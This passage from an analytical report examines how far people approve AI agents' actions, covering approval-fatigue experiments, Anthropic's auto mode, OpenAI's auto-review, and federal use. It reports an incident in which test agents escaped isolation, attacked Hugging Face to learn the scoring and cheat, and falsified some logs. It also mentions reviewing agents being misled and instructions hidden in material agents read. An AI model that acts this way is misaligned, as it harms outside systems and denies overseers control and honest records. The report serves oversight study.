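- The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

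The small share of irreversible actions is less reassuring than it looks. If an agent edits 500 files and then emails a customer, the email is about 0.2% of its actions but the only action that can't be undone.

### Records from outside the company

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study by researchers at Stanford University, collected almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic had reported.

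Users objected much more often once a turn was over, correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46% of prompts. This is review after the fact rather than authorization. It suits programming because a programmer can usually discard bad code before releasing it, but it can't undo a wrongly worded email that a customer has already read.

Users' objections didn't catch every problem. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, an automatic scanner found 0.47 newly introduced security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The share of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. Baumann and colleagues caution that their volunteers are early adopters. They also used AI models to label the users' objections.

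Tools that let agents act, for example by editing files or moving money, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein sorted 177,436 tools published for agents by whether they read data, analyze it or act, and estimated use from downloads, 90% of which were for software work. The downloads don't show whether anyone approved what the tools did.

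### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop reading what they approve. Fisher and Galluzzo warned at NIST about much the same problem, which they called "consent fatigue."

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't establish that, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it checks, even though it doesn't get tired. It would be more useful to know whether people approve dangerous requests less often than safe ones.

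Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

If a user catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, their approval is almost no evidence that a request is safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the user rejects 30 in all. About 8.6 dangerous requests would remain among the 970 approved, so the dangerous share would fall from 1% to 0.89%. If the user had caught nine of the ten, it would have fallen to about 0.1%.

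The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a replacement for manual review to promote. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an independent experiment, found a similar but less extreme result. Its participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions shown to them in prompts.

Fatigue is one cause, but many prompts are also hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show a short command that starts a script without showing that the script deletes a folder.

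People are more likely to say no when they have something meaningful to decide. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. They probably reject some plans because of taste more than danger, but the difference still supports Fisher and Galluzzo's proposal that people approve a "flight plan".

Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding, even when their workload fell. The study proposes, as a hypothesis for later research, that demanding supervision leads people to approve code they don't fully understand. Attackers could exploit this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

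### New defaults in coding and browsing agents

Anthropic introduced "auto mode" as an option for Claude Code in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14. A classifier, a separate piece of AI software, checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. In October the company said it would extend the default to most Claude apps the following week.

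OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent, in April. Codex works inside a sandbox, an area with restricted access to files and the internet, and needs permission to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second AI agent grants or refuses that permission. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need permission, and the second agent approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way after four of the refusals and asks the user about the other three, where previously the user would have faced all 720 prompts.

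Browsing agents vary more in whether they require approval. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Perplexity's Comet "proceeds autonomously once initiated", whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive operations. Someone booking a hotel may therefore get a last chance to check the price with ChatGPT Agent but not with Comet.

Auto mode and Auto-review resemble preset limits, since a person chooses the mode and the agent acts alone within it. But Anthropic or OpenAI writes most of the policy, and an AI model judges how it applies to each case, so the user no longer decides exactly where the limits are. What a model will judge "destructive" is also harder to predict than the effect of a $100 cap on refunds.

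Auto mode, the new default, adds a check for some users, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that bypassed permissions altogether. Users who had carefully reviewed every command before approving it lose a safeguard when they switch to auto mode.

The classifier performed better in Anthropic's tests. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and missed only six that a tester caught, so using both would have stopped 943. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

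Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Both companies admit that automated review has limits. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewing agent approved some commands after testers misled it, and that it can't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

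### The reasons developers give

Neither Anthropic's August announcement nor OpenAI's account of Auto-review mentions national security, China or military practice. Their reasons are convenience, productivity and safety.

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that asking for approval every time was safe, but wrote that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". By August it also claimed that company employees who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes, though those employees may have been more productive to begin with.

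OpenAI makes a similar argument. Trębacz and colleagues say frequent prompts frustrate users, who respond by giving the agent full access, writing overly broad permissions or approving commands they don't understand. They add that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. Like the military arguments, this one concerns decision speed, but the harm from waiting is lost output and there is no opponent.

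Customers give the same reasons. In *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai tells Anthropic, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." He runs three or four sessions at once and checks them when he needs to. But when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him, he checks its work by hand.

In its autonomy study, Anthropic also argues to legislators that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The testers' poor results support the objection to mandatory approval. However, the company has a commercial interest in the outcome, and its evidence comes mostly from programming. Its researchers accept that checking an agent's work is harder in law, medicine and finance, where it may take as much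 expertise as doing the work.

### Federal civilian agencies

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the totals are little help in finding out who approves what. Agencies reported 3,611 uses in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). NASA's rise from 18 to 425 accounts for about a fifth of the increase. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that the overall growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses.

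The inventories show that agencies use AI where mistakes could be serious. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that 54% of the Justice Department's AI uses support law enforcement and 45% of the Department of Veterans Affairs' uses support health care. But a "use" might be anything from a program that transcribes meetings to an agent that closes claims. There appears to be no public audit or count of federal agents that act without a person approving each action.

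The best available evidence is remarks by officials, such as the Agriculture Department manager whom Will quoted calling a human in the loop "untenable".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

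METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools because there was so much text. Some activity was missing from the data. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, which is a risk for any organization that plans to supervise agents by reading their logs afterward.

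The attack lasted about two and a half days, long enough for a person to intervene, so machine speed doesn't explain why nobody stopped it. According to California, OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so nobody could have approved each action. It relied on preset limits, which the agents got around, and on monitoring, which didn't lead anyone to stop them in time.

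Separate incidents also affected government systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). Civilian agencies therefore have reason to care how AI companies supervise agents, as well as how the agencies supervise their own.

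### Pressure for more oversight

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Its opening account of the causes doesn't blame military policy or a race with China.

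In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

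Other states are also demanding answers from OpenAI. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that accuses the company of failing to test and deploy its technology responsibly, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These officials are mainly concerned with how developers control experimental agents. Even if California wins, a retailer may still be free to let its refund agent work without asking for human approval. But a large penalty could make companies more cautious about letting agents act alone.

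### Which account fits the record

For coding agents, the common-cause account fits best. The companies cite overloaded reviewers, delay and lost output, which is almost exactly what the account predicts. These public reasons may be incomplete, but user behavior supports them. Programmers were already switching off approvals in late 2025, before Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". Each did so in their own settings, and it is hard to see why a military strategy would have influenced them.

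The two companies' relations with the Pentagon are also some evidence that defense contracts didn't drive the change. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, about two weeks after it sued the Pentagon. OpenAI, which had recently made a deal with the Pentagon, released Auto-review a month later. Two companies in such different positions would be less likely to make nearly the same change if defense contracts were driving it. This evidence is limited, because both had sold AI to the military and each could have been copying the other.

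If containment means that approvals stay as they were, it fails for coding agents. It holds up better where civilian law requires a person to decide. For example, California requires a licensed professional to make the decision to refuse care, and neither company's new default changes that. The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in also fits containment, because state officials responded to a harm with civilian law and demands for accountability.

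These records contain little direct evidence of spillover, but they can't rule it out because they don't include comparisons of approval settings between countries with different military policies, or between products with and without defense customers. The case for a common cause is fairly strong for programmers' agents, but much weaker for agents that handle benefits, insurance or refunds, because hardly anyone has published records of who approves what in those areas.
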